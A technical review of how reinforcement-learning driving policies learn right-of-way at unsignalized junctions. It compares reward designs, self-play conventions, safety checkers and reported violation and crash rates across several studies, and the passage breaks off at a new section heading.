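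Collins (2013), in *Spontaneous order*, quotes a paper in which Sugden argues that pure reasoning cannot settle a game like chicken. In his view, drivers also need experience of what others do, which ordinary drivers have and perfectly rational drivers with no experience would lack. For example, when two cars met at a bridge too narrow for both, Sugden expected the driver closer to the bridge to go first, by analogy with "first come, first served", and found that this was the local practice. A policy trained in simulation also relies on experience, but that experience comes from the right-of-way rule the programmer gave the traffic.

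Two policies that learned to wait can deadlock, which *A-DRIVE* (2022) defines as a state in which each vehicle is waiting for another. A deep Q-network is especially prone to this if it always picks the action with the highest estimated value. Two copies in mirror-image positions will make the same choice, and if they choose to wait, nothing in the scene changes, so they choose to wait again.

Random choice can end the standstill. *Efficient Intersection Control for Minimally Guided Vehicles* (2017) describes two cars at exactly the same distance and speed that both brake to a full stop, and proposes picking one at random to keep its speed. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) lets a stuck vehicle accelerate with a probability of 0.25. If two stopped cars did this independently, exactly one would start in 37.5% of attempts, and both would start in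 about 6%. Repeated attempts would nearly always clear the junction, but the cars would still need a way to stop when both start at once.

A rule can also avoid the deadlock by giving the two cars different roles. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2019) makes one car in each pair the leader, normally the one closer to the junction. If the distances are equal, the car on the right leads, and if neither rule picks a leader, a car going straight leads one that is turning. The follower chooses the action whose worst result is best. In the table above, the worst result of going is −3 and the worst result of waiting is 0, so the follower waits. The leader's choice assumes that the follower will wait, so the leader goes. But a car also acts as a follower when the rules name no leader, and if both cars do so, both wait.

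### What the two-car example leaves out

A real driver has more choices than going, waiting or slowing for one step. The driver can lift off the accelerator early, keep enough distance to stop and commit to crossing only near the end. With continuous speeds, the driver would have many ways of slowing down to look, each with a different delay and chance of avoiding a crash. The policy could then change gradually as q rises instead of switching at 0.69 or 0.9. The example shows the direction of the effect, but its thresholds don't apply to any real junction.

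Additional cars also change the calculation. If the ego vehicle has to cross the paths of two cars that decide independently, both have to give way, which happens with probability q². Going then beats a four-step wait only when q exceeds about 0.83. Waiting for two cars may also take longer, which would lower the threshold. Li and colleagues report that an earlier model, in which cars chose only between "stop" and "go", deadlocked in almost half of the simulation runs when six cars interacted.

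The most serious omission is that q stays fixed. Other drivers respond to how the ego vehicle behaves, and they may remember it. Even after a policy has finished training, its results can depend heavily on how the simulator models these responses. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares driving systems in two versions of the nuPlan benchmark. In one, the other cars replay recorded journeys without reacting to the ego vehicle. In the other, they react to it through the Intelligent Driver Model. On the same set of scenarios, Flow Planner scored 90.43 with replayed traffic and 83.31 with reactive traffic, and PLUTO fell from 88.89 to 78.11. These systems learned by imitating human drivers, and the scores cover driving in general, so the drop can't be attributed to right of way.

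Over many meetings, the ego vehicle's habits can change q. People who learn that it always stops have less reason to give way to it, so q falls and waiting becomes the right choice at every meeting. The reward then favors keeping the policy, even though its caution created the problem. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes this risk for vehicles that yield to every pedestrian. It proposes a vehicle that usually yields when necessary but always keeps a small probability of not yielding, so that pushing in front of it carries some risk.

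They tested such a vehicle with 27 people, each of whom crossed its path 20 times. The pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle 43%. The model fitted their behaviour best when it treated a "crash", which could include a mere invasion of personal space, as being as bad as losing only 3 seconds. That is far too low for a real collision, perhaps because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and a human operator could stop it at any moment. The experiment didn't include a vehicle that always yielded, so it doesn't show how much the threat of not yielding changed people's behaviour.

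Repeated meetings can also lead to cooperation. Shirado et al. (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, note that people often take turns giving way at junctions by tacit agreement. A driver who waits this time may expect to go first next time, but a single ten-step episode doesn't include a later meeting where that could happen.

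## Can a policy learn the rule itself?

A policy can learn which cars will stop without learning who legally goes first. Suppose another car has priority, but the ego vehicle could cross ahead of it without a crash because the other car is slow or would brake in time. A policy that has learned only to avoid crashes will go, even though the rule requires it to wait. Researchers therefore have to count right-of-way violations as well as crashes to tell whether a policy follows the rule. They also have to give the policy a reason to avoid harmless violations, since a collision penalty applies only when there is a collision.

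Zhang and colleagues did both in 2022, at a four-way junction with priority to the right.

### Traffic that keeps to the rule

Two simulators ran side by side. CARLA, which models a car's physics in detail, moved the ego vehicle. SUMO moved the other traffic, because its cars can obey right-of-way rules. Between one and ten SUMO cars drove through the junction, each turning left, turning right or going straight. The simulators exchanged updates on the cars each one moved.

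*Road Intersection Model in SUMO* (Krajzewicz and Erdmann, 2013) describes how SUMO's cars pass a junction, though the current program may differ somewhat. According to SUMO's *Intersections*, a car with right of way drives across without slowing down. A car without it prepares to brake as it approaches. At a set distance from the junction, it checks for conflicts with higher-priority traffic, then either brakes or accelerates across. If it has to wait, it stops at the end of its lane so that it has less distance to cover once a gap appears.

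Even a car with right of way may slow down if another vehicle is blocking its path through the junction. An ego vehicle that enters out of turn can therefore cross without a collision if the car it cuts off brakes. When that happens in training, the ego vehicle arrives earlier and the policy receives no penalty.

SUMO users can make drivers on a minor road merge more aggressively with an impatience setting, or use an outside program to make a car ignore right of way altogether. Zhang and colleagues kept the other cars compliant, so only the ego vehicle could break the rule.

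### Penalties for violations and rewards for waiting

Every policy lost 0.1 points per 0.1-second step until the drive ended. The penalty for a collision was 5 points plus twice the ego vehicle's speed in metres per second, or 15 points at the top speed of 5 metres per second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the time penalties for waiting forever add up to only 10 points (0.1 divided by 0.01), so never crossing is better than crashing at full speed. That may explain why the policies went through an early phase when they crashed less but often ran out of the 60 seconds allowed.

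The baseline policy had only these two penalties. Another policy also lost 5 points, at most once per drive, if it violated right of way. A third received a compliance reward of 0.1 points, and no time penalty, for each step it waited behind the line for a car with priority. Each second of proper waiting therefore added 1 point instead of subtracting 1.

After 20,000 training drives, each policy drove another 2,000 as a test. The baseline broke the rule in 33.3% of the test drives and crashed in 10.9%. Those rates were 26.5% and 6.7% with the single penalty, and 9.6% and 2.9% with the compliance reward.

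Even if every crash involved a violation, the baseline still broke the rule without crashing in at least 22.4% of drives. At least two thirds of its violations therefore carried no collision penalty. Some were probably mild, because the test also counts entries that don't force anyone to brake.

Near the end of training, the policy trained with the single penalty was still breaking the rule in roughly 30% of drives, so it had probably received the penalty thousands of times. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' view that the policy learned little from the penalty because too few training drives contained it.

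A more likely reason is that the penalty is rare among individual steps. The network learns from small samples of its 5,000 most recent steps. If a drive lasts 20 seconds, or 200 steps, those steps cover 25 drives, and at a violation rate of 30% only seven or eight of them carry the penalty. If the policy waits properly for five seconds in half of the drives, about 600 steps carry the compliance reward. The program picks surprising steps more often, which partly makes up for the difference. The penalty also comes only when the car enters the junction, sometimes well after the decision to go, whereas the compliance reward comes while the car is complying.

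The size of the penalty is a weaker explanation. Without discounting, the 5-point penalty equals the reward lost to a five-second delay, so a violation would increase the total reward only if giving way took longer than that. Discounting raises this threshold, because the penalty comes at the junction, while the reward lost to a delay comes later, at the end of the trip.

With the compliance reward, the policy began to obey the rule after about 6,000 drives, but it waited so long that it often ran out of time. Its success rate recovered only after about 14,000 drives. The scoring encouraged this waiting because it has no bonus for arriving. While cars with priority keep coming, a policy earns more reward by waiting behind the line than by finishing the trip. In the final test, however, this policy never ran out of time.

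### Did the baseline see who had priority?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the baseline's violations that a policy can't learn the rule just by driving among cars that obey it. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what the baseline could observe.

The observation, as described, includes each nearby car's speed, distance and priority flag, but not the road it is on. Without the flag, a car from the right and a car from the left look identical at the same speed and distance, although the ego vehicle must wait for one and may go ahead of the other. If the baseline lacked the flag, it could have followed the rule only by waiting for every car or by watching for a while to see which ones braked, so its failure would mainly show that it lacked the information. If the baseline had the flag, it broke the rule in a third of drives even though its input showed which cars had priority. That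 would be much stronger evidence that obedient traffic and a visible rule are not enough for a policy to learn the rule.

The paper does not make clear whether the baseline policy had the flag. It gives only one definition of the observation and mentions only rewards as the difference between the policies, which suggests that all three had the flag. But it describes only the two policies with rule rewards as using the "traffic rule monitor", the component that supplies the flag. It also presents the baseline as the usual set-up of earlier work and cites Leurent and Mercat, whose policy had no priority input. Zhang's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Anticipatory Behavior Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, describes the experiment in nearly the same words and does not answer the question.

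The comparison between the single penalty and the compliance reward doesn't have this problem, because both policies used the monitor. The drop from 26.5% to 9.6% is therefore the experiment's clearest result. It shows that the form of a reward can matter a great deal even when the policy has information about who has priority.

A newer experiment separates the effect of seeing traffic lights from the effect of being rewarded for obeying them. *DriveZero* (2026) first added the state of the lights to a policy's input, which improved its scores in all six versions of the nuPlan driving benchmark that it used. Adding a reward for obeying the lights then cut red-light violations by about half, from 3.88% to 2.03%, even though the policy could already see the lights. All six benchmark scores fell when the reward was added, because nuPlan doesn't count red-light violations in its score. These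 percentages may not carry over to right of way at junctions without signals, where the driver also has to work out which other car the rule concerns.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that a policy without priority in its observation, like Leurent and Mercat's, can be used only with the priorities it was trained on. A priority flag in the observation could remove this limit, but they didn't test whether it does. They trained and tested at one junction, with a fixed starting position for the ego vehicle, and left other junctions to future work.

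### Adding the safety checker

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues combined the compliance reward with their safety checker. The checker brakes for the policy in a dangerous situation and can also deduct 0.1 points for each step in which the policy fails to brake. They tried each method alone and both together.

| Version, all with the compliance reward | Reached the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time | Broke the rule |
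| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checker | 97.1% | 2.9% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Deduction only | 88.2% | 11.7% | 0.1% | 28.2% |
| Braking only | 96.4% | 0% | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| Braking and deduction | 98.6% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.6% |

With the deduction alone, the policy did about as badly as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a car that has already crossed the stop line when another car with priority approaches. Driving on is the fastest way out of danger, so the policy learns to do that instead of waiting. By their definition, braking would also have stopped the deduction. But a car past the line gets no compliance reward for standing still and is still penalized for lost time, so it has a reason to drive on. This doesn't fully explain why the policy did so much better without the deduction.

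Automatic braking eliminated collisions in 2,000 drives, though by the usual statistical rule of thumb the true crash rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. Braking also reduced violations, even though the checker tests for danger and not for priority. This is presumably because a car that brakes for approaching traffic often also stays behind the line. However, braking caused some drives to run out of time.

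The checker remained active during the test, so the 2.6% figure reflects the policy and the checker together. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the policy drove with the checker switched off. The policy might have learned to wait by itself or relied on the checker to stop it.

### One policy for both sides of the rule

At Zhang's junction, the ego vehicle always had the same road on its right. A policy for general use has to wait when it is on the minor road and go first when it is on the major road. *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Capasso, Maramotti and colleagues, 2021) trained a single policy to do both.

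Training used self-play, so a copy of the same learning network drove every car. At the start of a drive, each car was randomly assigned a route and a stop sign, a yield sign or no sign. Having no sign meant that the car was on the main road. The signs determined which car had priority, and cars with the same sign had to give way to traffic from the right. At the largest junction, both lanes of a road shared a sign, and the signs changed at fixed intervals so that they stayed the same while a car crossed.

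The network received simple pictures of the 50 by 50 metres around its car, the ego vehicle. One showed the road, one the planned route, one the ego vehicle's own sign, and one the vehicles. In the picture of the vehicles, colour served as a priority flag. Black cars had priority over the ego vehicle, which was white, and other white cars had to give way to it. In his doctoral thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Action*, Maramotti explains that the picture of signs leaves out those of other drivers because the network might mistake another road's stop sign for its own and stop when no car was there.

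Random signs prevent the policy from tying its behaviour to a place. Suppose a car from the south meets one from the west. In one drive, the southern car has a stop sign and sees the western car in black. In the next, the signs are swapped and it sees the western car in white. "Always wait when coming from the south" fails in many drives, while "wait for black cars" works in both. Without the colours, changing the signs would recreate the hidden-priority problem from the invented junction, where no single choice suits both roads. If the signs never changed, each approach would always come with the same colours, and the network could learn to act on the approach and ignore the colours.

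The rewards must also make the colours worth using. A car gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for running out of time. In a crash, it lost 1 point if the other car had priority and 0.5 otherwise. It also earned a little for speed, but over a given distance that added up to the same total however long the car waited, so waiting reduced the car's return only through discounting and the time limit.

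Crossing ahead of a car with priority therefore cost nothing unless the two collided, and the difference between the crash penalties is a weak incentive. As an invented example, suppose that waiting reduces the discounted value of arriving from 1 to 0.9, and that the other car gives way with probability q. A driver without priority does better by going if:

$$q - (1-q) > 0.9 \quad\text{or}\quad q > 0.95$$

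For a driver with priority, who would lose only 0.5 in a crash, the condition is:

$$q - 0.5(1-q) > 0.9 \quad\text{or}\quad q > 0.933$$

The two thresholds are almost the same, but self-play can amplify a small difference. If drivers with priority go slightly more often, the others meet more cars that don't stop, so they learn to wait. Drivers with priority then meet more cars that give way, so they go even more often. The colours work as a shared signal for which of two copies of one policy should go, like a convention in the game of chicken. With equal penalties, the same process might even have settled on the reverse rule, in which drivers with priority wait. Capasso and colleagues report no training with equal penalties, so it is unclear how much their 0.5-point difference contributed.

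### How often the cars took their proper turn

Capasso and colleagues trained the policy at three junctions, with three, four and eight entry lanes. They first measured how it drove under each sign, in traffic of varying density. The car reached its goal in at least 97% of drives, even with a stop sign at the largest junction.

Since that test didn't show which car had gone first, they ran another 9,000 episodes at each junction. One car started in each lane, all at the same speed, so that they would arrive almost together. An episode counted as a violation if any car crossed before one that had priority over it.

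| Junction | Average speed, no sign | Yield sign | Stop sign | Episodes with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three entry lanes | 8.5 m/s | 8.3 m/s | 8.1 m/s | 1.5% |
| Four entry lanes | 8.4 m/s | 7.9 m/s | 7.4 m/s | 1.0% |
| Eight entry lanes | 8.2 m/s | 7.4 m/s | 5.9 m/s | 13.7% |

The same network drove more slowly when its sign gave it lower priority, and the difference was greater at larger junctions. The violation rates show that it followed both roles as intended in most encounters with copies of itself.

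The 13.7% overstates how often each car broke the rule, because eight cars had a chance to break it in each episode. If they did so independently, the rate per car would be about 1.8%, compared with about 0.5% at the smallest junction and 0.25% at the middle one. The largest junction is still clearly the hardest. Capasso and colleagues suggest that its wider spaces let cars attempt risky crossings more often.

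These rates aren't comparable with Zhang's 9.6% or 2.6%. Zhang and colleagues counted any entry while a car with priority was near, even if the ego vehicle crossed well ahead of it, and they monitored one car per drive. Capasso and colleagues examined the crossing order of cars that arrived together. They also excluded junctions where all roads had the same sign, because every driver might have a car on the right, leaving nobody able to start. Their policy was therefore never trained at a junction like Zhang's, where no road has a sign.

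### The test on recorded traffic

To test whether the policy could handle human drivers, Capasso and colleagues placed it in recordings from inD, a collection of drone footage of four German junctions. The ten hours of recordings included 7,386 moving cars, trucks and buses. Over 99% of the 2,702 drives ended successfully, and none ran out of time.

The recorded vehicles followed their original paths and couldn't react to the policy's car, which wasn't in the recording. Capasso and colleagues therefore gave the learned policy the lowest priority throughout and removed the vehicles that started in its lane. The test shows that the policy could find gaps in human traffic at junctions it had not trained on, but not whether it would go when it had priority, since it never did. A policy that had learned only to wait for everybody could have scored just as well if it found a gap in time.

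Maramotti adds that some of the entries looked risky, especially when another vehicle reached the junction after the policy's car had already entered. He attributes this to the training, in which the other cars could perceive the policy's car and negotiate with it. The policy had learned to enter gaps that are safe if the other driver slows down, but recorded vehicles do not react to the policy's car.

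The comparison with a hand-written method has a similar limit, because the tested car again always had a stop sign. Capasso and colleagues tested a program that stops at the line, predicts when each approaching car will arrive if it keeps a constant speed, and goes once the shortest of these times exceeds a threshold. In light and medium traffic, both methods succeeded in more than 99% of drives. In heavy traffic, the hand-written program often ran out of time, while the learned policy kept finding gaps. However, Capasso and colleagues had set the program's threshold so that it never crashed, which also made it cautious.

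### Rules that depend on what the car did earlier

At the smallest junction, cars with a stop sign averaged 8.1 metres per second, only 5% slower than cars on the main road. An average this high suggests that many drove past the sign without stopping. The reward gave them no reason to stop, because it used the stop sign only to mark a car as low priority.

A reward for obeying stop signs has to depend on what the car did earlier. Two cars can enter a junction at the same place and speed even though one stopped at the line, as the sign requires, and the other only slowed down. A reward based only on the present situation and action would be the same for both cars.

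*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* solves this with a reward machine, a small table of states that keeps track of what has happened so far. For its residential area, where a car must stop once at each junction on an ordinary road and never on a priority road, the machine needs four states:

| State | The car stops at the junction | The car drives on |
| --- | --- | --- |
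| On a priority road | Rule broken | State for the road it enters |
| On an ordinary road, not yet stopped | Stopped once | Rule broken |
| On an ordinary road, stopped once | Rule broken | State for the road it enters |
| Rule broken | No change | No change |

Suppose a car drives along an ordinary road, stops for one time unit, turns onto a priority road and drives past the next junction to its destination. The machine moves from "not yet stopped" to "stopped once" to "on a priority road", and the car receives 1 point on arrival. If the car skips the stop, the machine moves to "rule broken" and stays there, so the car receives no points even if it drives the rest of the route the same way and reaches its destination.

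The learning program keeps a separate set of action values for each state of the machine. At the junction, staying put has a high value in the state "not yet stopped" and none in "stopped once", although the car is in the same place. So the policy can learn to stop once and then drive on.

The program in this study had to work out the machine from the rewards. It began with a guess, collected the drives whose rewards contradicted that guess, and built a new machine that fitted them. In the driving example, it found the best policy within 100,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learning with a record of which events had occurred earned close to zero reward for up to two million steps. That record can show that the car has stopped, but not whether it stopped at this junction.

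The example is much simpler than real traffic. The car moves on a basic map with four actions (straight, left, right and stay) and has no other cars to yield to. A fixed stop of one time unit would be dangerous with traffic on the priority road, because the car would have to drive off whether or not the road was clear. An all-way stop would need a larger machine, because the order of arrival also depends on when the other drivers stopped.

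### Priority in work from 2025 and 2026

Many recent studies leave priority out of both the observation and the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) uses highway-env, with ten other cars that yield by road priority when they predict a collision within two seconds. The policy observes vehicle movements, its route and its task, but no priorities. This is essentially the 2019 setup, in which the rule affects the policy only through the other cars' behavior.

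*A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lets its policy observe the positions and velocities of five cars at a junction without signals. The reward has two parts:

$$r = -\alpha\left(\frac{v - v_{\text{ref}}}{v_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2 - \beta\sum_i \frac{1}{d_i^2 + \delta}$$

The first part penalizes driving faster or slower than the reference speed, v_ref. The second penalizes closeness to each other car, where d_i is the distance to car i, and α, β and δ are constants. The penalty is calculated the same way for every car, so passing 10 metres in front of a car with priority incurs the same penalty as passing 10 metres in front of one that should wait. A policy may learn from this reward to keep a safe distance from other cars, but it can learn who goes first only from how the others drive.

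Other researchers do reward following the rules. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalizes violations heavily, gives a moderate reward for correct stops at red lights and pedestrian crossings, and deducts the same amount for unnecessary stops. The deduction is meant to prevent the excessive waiting that Zhang's policy showed for part of its training. Rewards based on the distance to the stopping point still didn't produce reliable stops, so the designers added a "virtual leader", an imaginary vehicle ahead that makes the car brake. Like Zhang and colleagues, they ended up combining a reward with a separate mechanism that enforces the behaviour.

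Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, use penalties on a much larger scale. Their self-play simulator deducts points for each traffic-rule violation and can also stop the offending car or remove it from the scene. It varies the reward weights between episodes, so the policy doesn't train with one fixed penalty for breaking a rule. An input may have no effect on the policy if no such reward is tied to it. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), for example, found no evidence that its policy used the stop lines it could observe.

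*Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) uses "right of way" differently, to mean a protected area around each vehicle, and scores drivers by how far they intrude on other vehicles' areas. This definition suits lane changes, where the question is how much room to leave, but it doesn't determine which of two cars should enter a junction first.

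*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in writing the law into the reward. Its driver is a neural network that turns a camera image and text into throttle and steering commands. The network first learns to copy an expert. It then proposes several actions for each recorded scene, and a program checks them against parts of the British Highway Code on speed, following distance and priority. An action scores 1 for each applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for each one it breaks. The reward is the average of these scores, plus a small bonus for rules satisfied and minus a penalty for departing from the expert's action.

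The priority rule covers pedestrians and cyclists, such as people waiting to cross a road the car is turning into. The program records a violation if the car should yield but doesn't start to slow down. In the best version, the share of rule checks passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%, and the priority check found no violations in the test scenes.

This training is almost the reverse of Leurent and Mercat's. The program projects the car's own movement a short way ahead and other road users don't react, so the policy can't learn from them whether they will stop. It learns to yield from the expert's example and the written rule. The check depends on a separate vision model to detect the pedestrian, and if that model misses somebody, the program may treat the rule as not applying. Giving way also means waiting until the person has crossed, and a test on single recorded scenes can't show whether the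 car would do that after it begins to brake.

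## Who gives way when training contains no priority rule?

In the 2019 experiment, a programmer decided which cars would brake, and the policy adapted to them. In self-play, copies of the learning policy replace the programmed cars, so the traffic changes whenever the policy does. Capasso and colleagues still gave their copies signs, colours and unequal crash penalties, which indicated each car's role. If designers leave all of these out, the cars have to learn from one another which goes first at a junction.

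### An order that nobody programmed

In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other cars, so the transition dynamics depend on the policy itself. The probability q that the other car gives way was a fixed property of the traffic in the invented ten-step junction, but in self-play it is how often the policy gives way when it is in the other car's position.

As with Capasso's cars, self-play can amplify a small difference between drivers, and here chance alone can create that difference. In the earlier two-driver game, going and waiting were worth the same if the other driver went about 53% of the time. Suppose cars on a main road and a side road both start at that rate, and chance raises the main-road rate to 60%. For a side-road car, going is now worth 2.2 points and waiting is worth 3.6, so side-road cars learn to wait and main-road cars learn to go.

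If chance instead lowers the main-road rate to 45%, going is worth 4.15 points to a side-road car and waiting is worth 2.7. Side-road cars learn to go, and main-road cars learn to wait for them. This is the opposite of what the law requires, but it avoids just as many crashes and earns the two drivers the same total.

The cars may use something other than the type of road to settle who yields. Any difference that both cars can observe can work, such as which one is closer, faster or larger. Distance has a natural advantage because a car that is nearly at the junction will soon be out of the way, so letting it pass delays the other driver only slightly. A stop line, by contrast, gives a driver a reason to wait only if other drivers already behave differently because of it.

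### First to arrive, first to leave

In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) looked for a priority order among cars that all shared one network. A car gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for hitting another car or leaving the road. Both cars in a collision lost the point, whoever had caused it. Cars also lost small amounts for abrupt changes of action and for the distance still to go.

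Each car had a simulated lidar that measured the distance to the nearest object in many directions, up to 50 metres away. The network received the last five readings, so it could estimate other cars' speeds. For the right-of-way test, the cars followed fixed tracks through a junction copied from a real one, and the policy controlled only their acceleration.

Pal and colleagues define right of way by order of arrival: the car that reaches the junction first should also leave it first. If car i arrives at time $t^a_i$ and leaves at time $t^d_i$, a pair of cars breaks the rule when:

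$$t^a_i < t^a_j \quad\text{and}\quad t^d_i > t^d_j$$

At the end of training, the cars followed this order 85.25% of the time, plus or minus 8.9 percentage points. This rate rose during training, while the share of cars that failed to reach their destinations fell.

It is hard to tell how much of the 85% reflects giving way. If one car arrives five seconds before another and needs three seconds to cross, it leaves first even if the drivers ignore each other. Pal and colleagues do not give the rate for cars that ignore each other, which would be a fair baseline. The junction also had traffic signals. If one car waits at a red light while a later one drives through on green, the pair counts as a violation, although both drivers have obeyed the law.

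The printed definition also doesn't match the rule in words about which car is the violator. It counts car i, which arrived first and left last, as failing to respect car j's right, but under the rule in words, j is the violator because it went ahead of i. This makes no difference if the percentage counts pairs of cars. If it counts individual cars, the percentage could change considerably, because one slow car overtaken by three others would count as one violator instead of three.

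Pal and colleagues expect this order because serving the first to arrive minimizes the average wait when every crossing takes equally long, but other orders can minimize it too. Suppose cars A, B and C arrive at 0, 1 and 2 seconds and each occupies the junction for three seconds. In order of arrival, they wait 0, 2 and 4 seconds. If C goes before B, C waits 1 second and B waits 5, so the total is still 6. The total rises only if A has to wait while the junction is empty. A reward for quick trips therefore explains why a car enters an empty junction, but not why waiting cars would go in order of arrival.

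Their experiments with traffic signals show more plainly that self-play can produce a convention. The cars observed each signal as one of three numbers, without being told which colour each number stood for. To plot the results, the researchers had to watch each trained policy and work out which number it treated as red. A car trained alone did not need the signals. Cars trained in denser traffic violated them less often, and so did cars with less reliable sensors, which could not safely cross on red.

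On a one-way highway, faster cars settled on the right and slower ones on the left, as is the convention in countries that drive on the left.

### Sixty-three conflicts in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026) tests priority more directly. Laur Sisask, Ardi Tampuu and Tambet Matiisen, who hope to put a self-play policy on real roads, trained a policy on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. The map has 436 kilometres of lanes and includes roundabouts, junctions with signals and small residential junctions with priority to the right.

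Each training episode placed 32 cars, most of them moving and the rest parked, in an area 200 metres square. The cars earned points for reaching waypoints and, at a much lower rate, for staying in motion. They lost points for collisions, hitting the edge of the road, crossing a red light and accelerating harshly, but not for crossing the line at a stop or yield sign.

This omission was partly deliberate. The map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers treated every stop or yield line as a yield line, because yield signs are much more common in Tartu. They wanted the car to stop at a line only if another vehicle was coming, so a penalty for crossing it would have punished correct driving on an empty road.

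Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes at junctions and roundabouts to find out which car gave way. One car approached on the main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed to collide if both kept their speed. The same policy, a Transformer network with about 638,000 parameters, drove both cars.

None of the 63 scenes ended in a collision. The main-road car gave way in 59% of them, even though it had priority, and the side-road car gave way in only 41%. The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy and ran every scene again. The outcome changed in one scene, where the side-road car had previously gone first and now waited, as the law requires.

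With only 63 scenes, a split of 59% to 41% is too close to even to show a real preference for the side road. But 62 of the scenes turned out the same way twice, so the order within each scene was not a matter of luck. Something the policy could observe determined who went first, perhaps the cars' speeds or the shape of the junction. Sisask and colleagues do not analyse what it was, and their second run shows only that it was very rarely the stop line.

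The absence of crashes in the 63 scenes is also limited evidence. By the usual rule of thumb, the true crash rate could still be nearly 5%, and the researchers chose the scenes by hand.

### Stop signs and cars that do not cooperate

Sisask and colleagues also tested their policies in CARLA, where other software drives the surrounding cars. The benchmark counts a violation whenever a car fails to stop properly at a stop sign. The researchers watched recordings of 117 such violations and sorted them by what happened.

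| What the policy's car did | Share of 117 violations |
| --- | --- |
| Did not stop, with no other vehicle present or none it had to interact with | 62% |
| Stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| Did not stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

Most of these cars treated the stop sign as a yield sign. Training encouraged this, because stopping at an empty junction only delays reaching the next waypoint. About 16 cases were dangerous because the car drove on when there was another vehicle to stop for.

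The Transformer policy also hit other vehicles 15 times in CARLA. Two of these collisions happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop, where order of arrival decides who goes. The policy received only the current state of the scene, which does not show which of two waiting cars stopped first, so it could not have followed the rule reliably even with a reward for doing so. The second network in the study had a memory, but the researchers did not test it on the 63 junction scenes.

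Some other failures look like habits that work only when the other drivers are copies of the same policy. On CARLA routes, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another was coming towards it. Both drivers braked, and then neither moved to clear the road. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures in Waymax, a simulator built on recorded traffic scenes. In 11% of them, the policy's car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it from the side or behind. A copy of the policy might have braked or made room.

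They conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. The evidence is only suggestive, because CARLA also differs from the training world in its roads and physics. But the conclusion is consistent with what self-play rewards, since a policy can enter tighter gaps than it could manage alone if the other driver usually helps to avoid a crash.

The pedestrians in the Tartu simulator were not copies of the policy, but walked along fixed paths and never reacted to cars. In 64 test scenes with a pedestrian moving over a crosswalk, the policy let the pedestrian go first in 85%, usually by passing behind. When the pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, the policy stopped in only 39% of scenes. No reward term covered crosswalks in either case. The car had to give way to a walking pedestrian, who would not stop for it, but a waiting pedestrian left its path clear.

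### Caution as a second source of aggression

A car may push ahead because it has learned that others will brake, or because it receives a smaller penalty for crashing. Many self-play systems deliberately create this second kind of aggression by giving each car its own reward weights.

In the Tartu study, the penalty for hitting another vehicle was:

$$R_{\text{collision}} = -C\,(1 + 0.1v)$$

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second, and C is a number between 0 and 1 drawn at random for each car. The policy receives its own car's C as an input, so one network can learn a range of driving styles. It does not receive any other car's C.

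Suppose that going first instead of waiting is worth d points in saved time. Ignoring anything that happens after a crash, going is better when the other car gives way with a probability of at least:

$$q = \frac{C(1+0.1v)}{C(1+0.1v)+d}$$

As an invented example, suppose a car enters at 5 metres per second and d is 0.05. With C at 1, the crash penalty is 1.5 points and the threshold is about 0.97. If C is 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.15 points and the threshold to 0.75. If nine drivers in ten give way, the car with C at 1 should wait and the car with C at 0.1 should go, although both face the same traffic under the same rule.

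The simulator widened this difference by ending the drive after a crash only if the car's C was 0.5 or higher. Such a car also lost all its later rewards, while a car with a lower C could keep collecting them.

Sisask and colleagues checked how C affected crashes during the last tenth of the Transformer's training. Pairs of cars that both had a C below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the cars had a C below 0.1, though only about 19% of pairs should include such a car if the weights are independent. The other car's C made little difference. The researchers' explanation is that avoiding a crash is a joint effort, so one driver can do only so much. They did not measure how C affected who went first at a junction, so the claim that a low penalty makes a car push ahead is a prediction based on the reward.

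Both cars in each of the 63 Tartu conflicts had C at its maximum, which made them as averse to collisions as the training allowed. The side-road cars that went first therefore did not do so because of reckless settings.

Random reward weights also help break the symmetry between identical copies of the policy. Wu and colleagues warn that self-play can otherwise settle into "degenerate, perfectly symmetric equilibria". They also vary the cars' handling and add scripted cars that drive in a default, assertive or cautious mode and may change mode during an episode. The learning policy therefore meets some drivers that do not respond as a copy of it would.

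### What Gigaflow rewards at a stop line

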